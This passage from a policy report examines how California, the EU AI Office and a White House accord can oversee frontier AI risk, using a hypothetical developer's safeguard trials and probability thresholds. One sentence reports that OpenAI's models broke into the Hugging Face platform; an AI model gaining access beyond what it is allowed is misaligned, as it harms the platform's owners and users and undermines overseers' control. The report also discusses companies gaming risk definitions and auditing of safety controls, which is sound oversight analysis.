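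In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A subpoena is a good way to obtain internal drafts like the one with the 0.15% estimate. In November, Bonta sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Whether someone acted knowingly depends on what they believed, so OpenAI's internal records could matter a great deal.

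### What the EU can inspect

The European Commission's AI Office can check more of the table than California can. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and get the access it needs to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. The Commission's spokesman told reporters in September that it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

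With these powers, officials could ask the hypothetical developer for its drafts, its panel's protocol and its full distribution, then run their own 50 campaigns against the safeguards. They could test every reading to some extent, but they couldn't measure the 2% probability of an attempt any better than anyone else.

Officials would still need a threshold to compare the results with. Under the Code of Practice, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and these are often capability thresholds. If the hypothetical developer's criteria mention only capabilities, the office can check whether the model has those capabilities and whether the developer's reasoning is sound, but it can't conclude that the model exceeds a 0.1% limit. If the criteria include a probability, the office should make the developer specify in advance which kind of probability it means, to prevent "risk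 hacking", where companies pick a convenient interpretation.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. 高 describes the channel as a tool for people who work with AI providers, which could include the contractors that California's protections leave out. But confidentiality alone does not protect anyone from losing a contract.

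EU regulators may not know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Regulators are also limited by staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect. If a full audit took six people four months, the unit could complete 18 a year if it did nothing else. Companies often replace a model or its safeguards within months, so regulators will probably have to save full audits for the models that worry them most.

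### The auditors in the White House accord

In the United States, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight they agreed to. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they are working. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers.

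The outside auditor's task relates most directly to the physical reading, but covers only part of it. Suppose a control had to stop at least 90% of attack campaigns. The invented developer's safeguards stopped 92% in its own trial, so an auditor who confirmed that figure could report that the safeguards were working. But if the yearly probability of an attempt were 3% instead of 2%, the yearly chance of disaster would be 0.12%, and the model would breach the example threshold even with those safeguards working. The accord doesn't require the auditor to estimate that chance. It also doesn't require anyone to check an assessor's sincerity or a panel's pooling rule, although a company could add such checks to its own controls.

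The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start before the companies have settled the standards that the controls are supposed to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. If the companies want to know more than whether their controls work, they could use the month between the two deadlines to write down a risk threshold, say what kind of probability it limits, and ask the auditors to check it.
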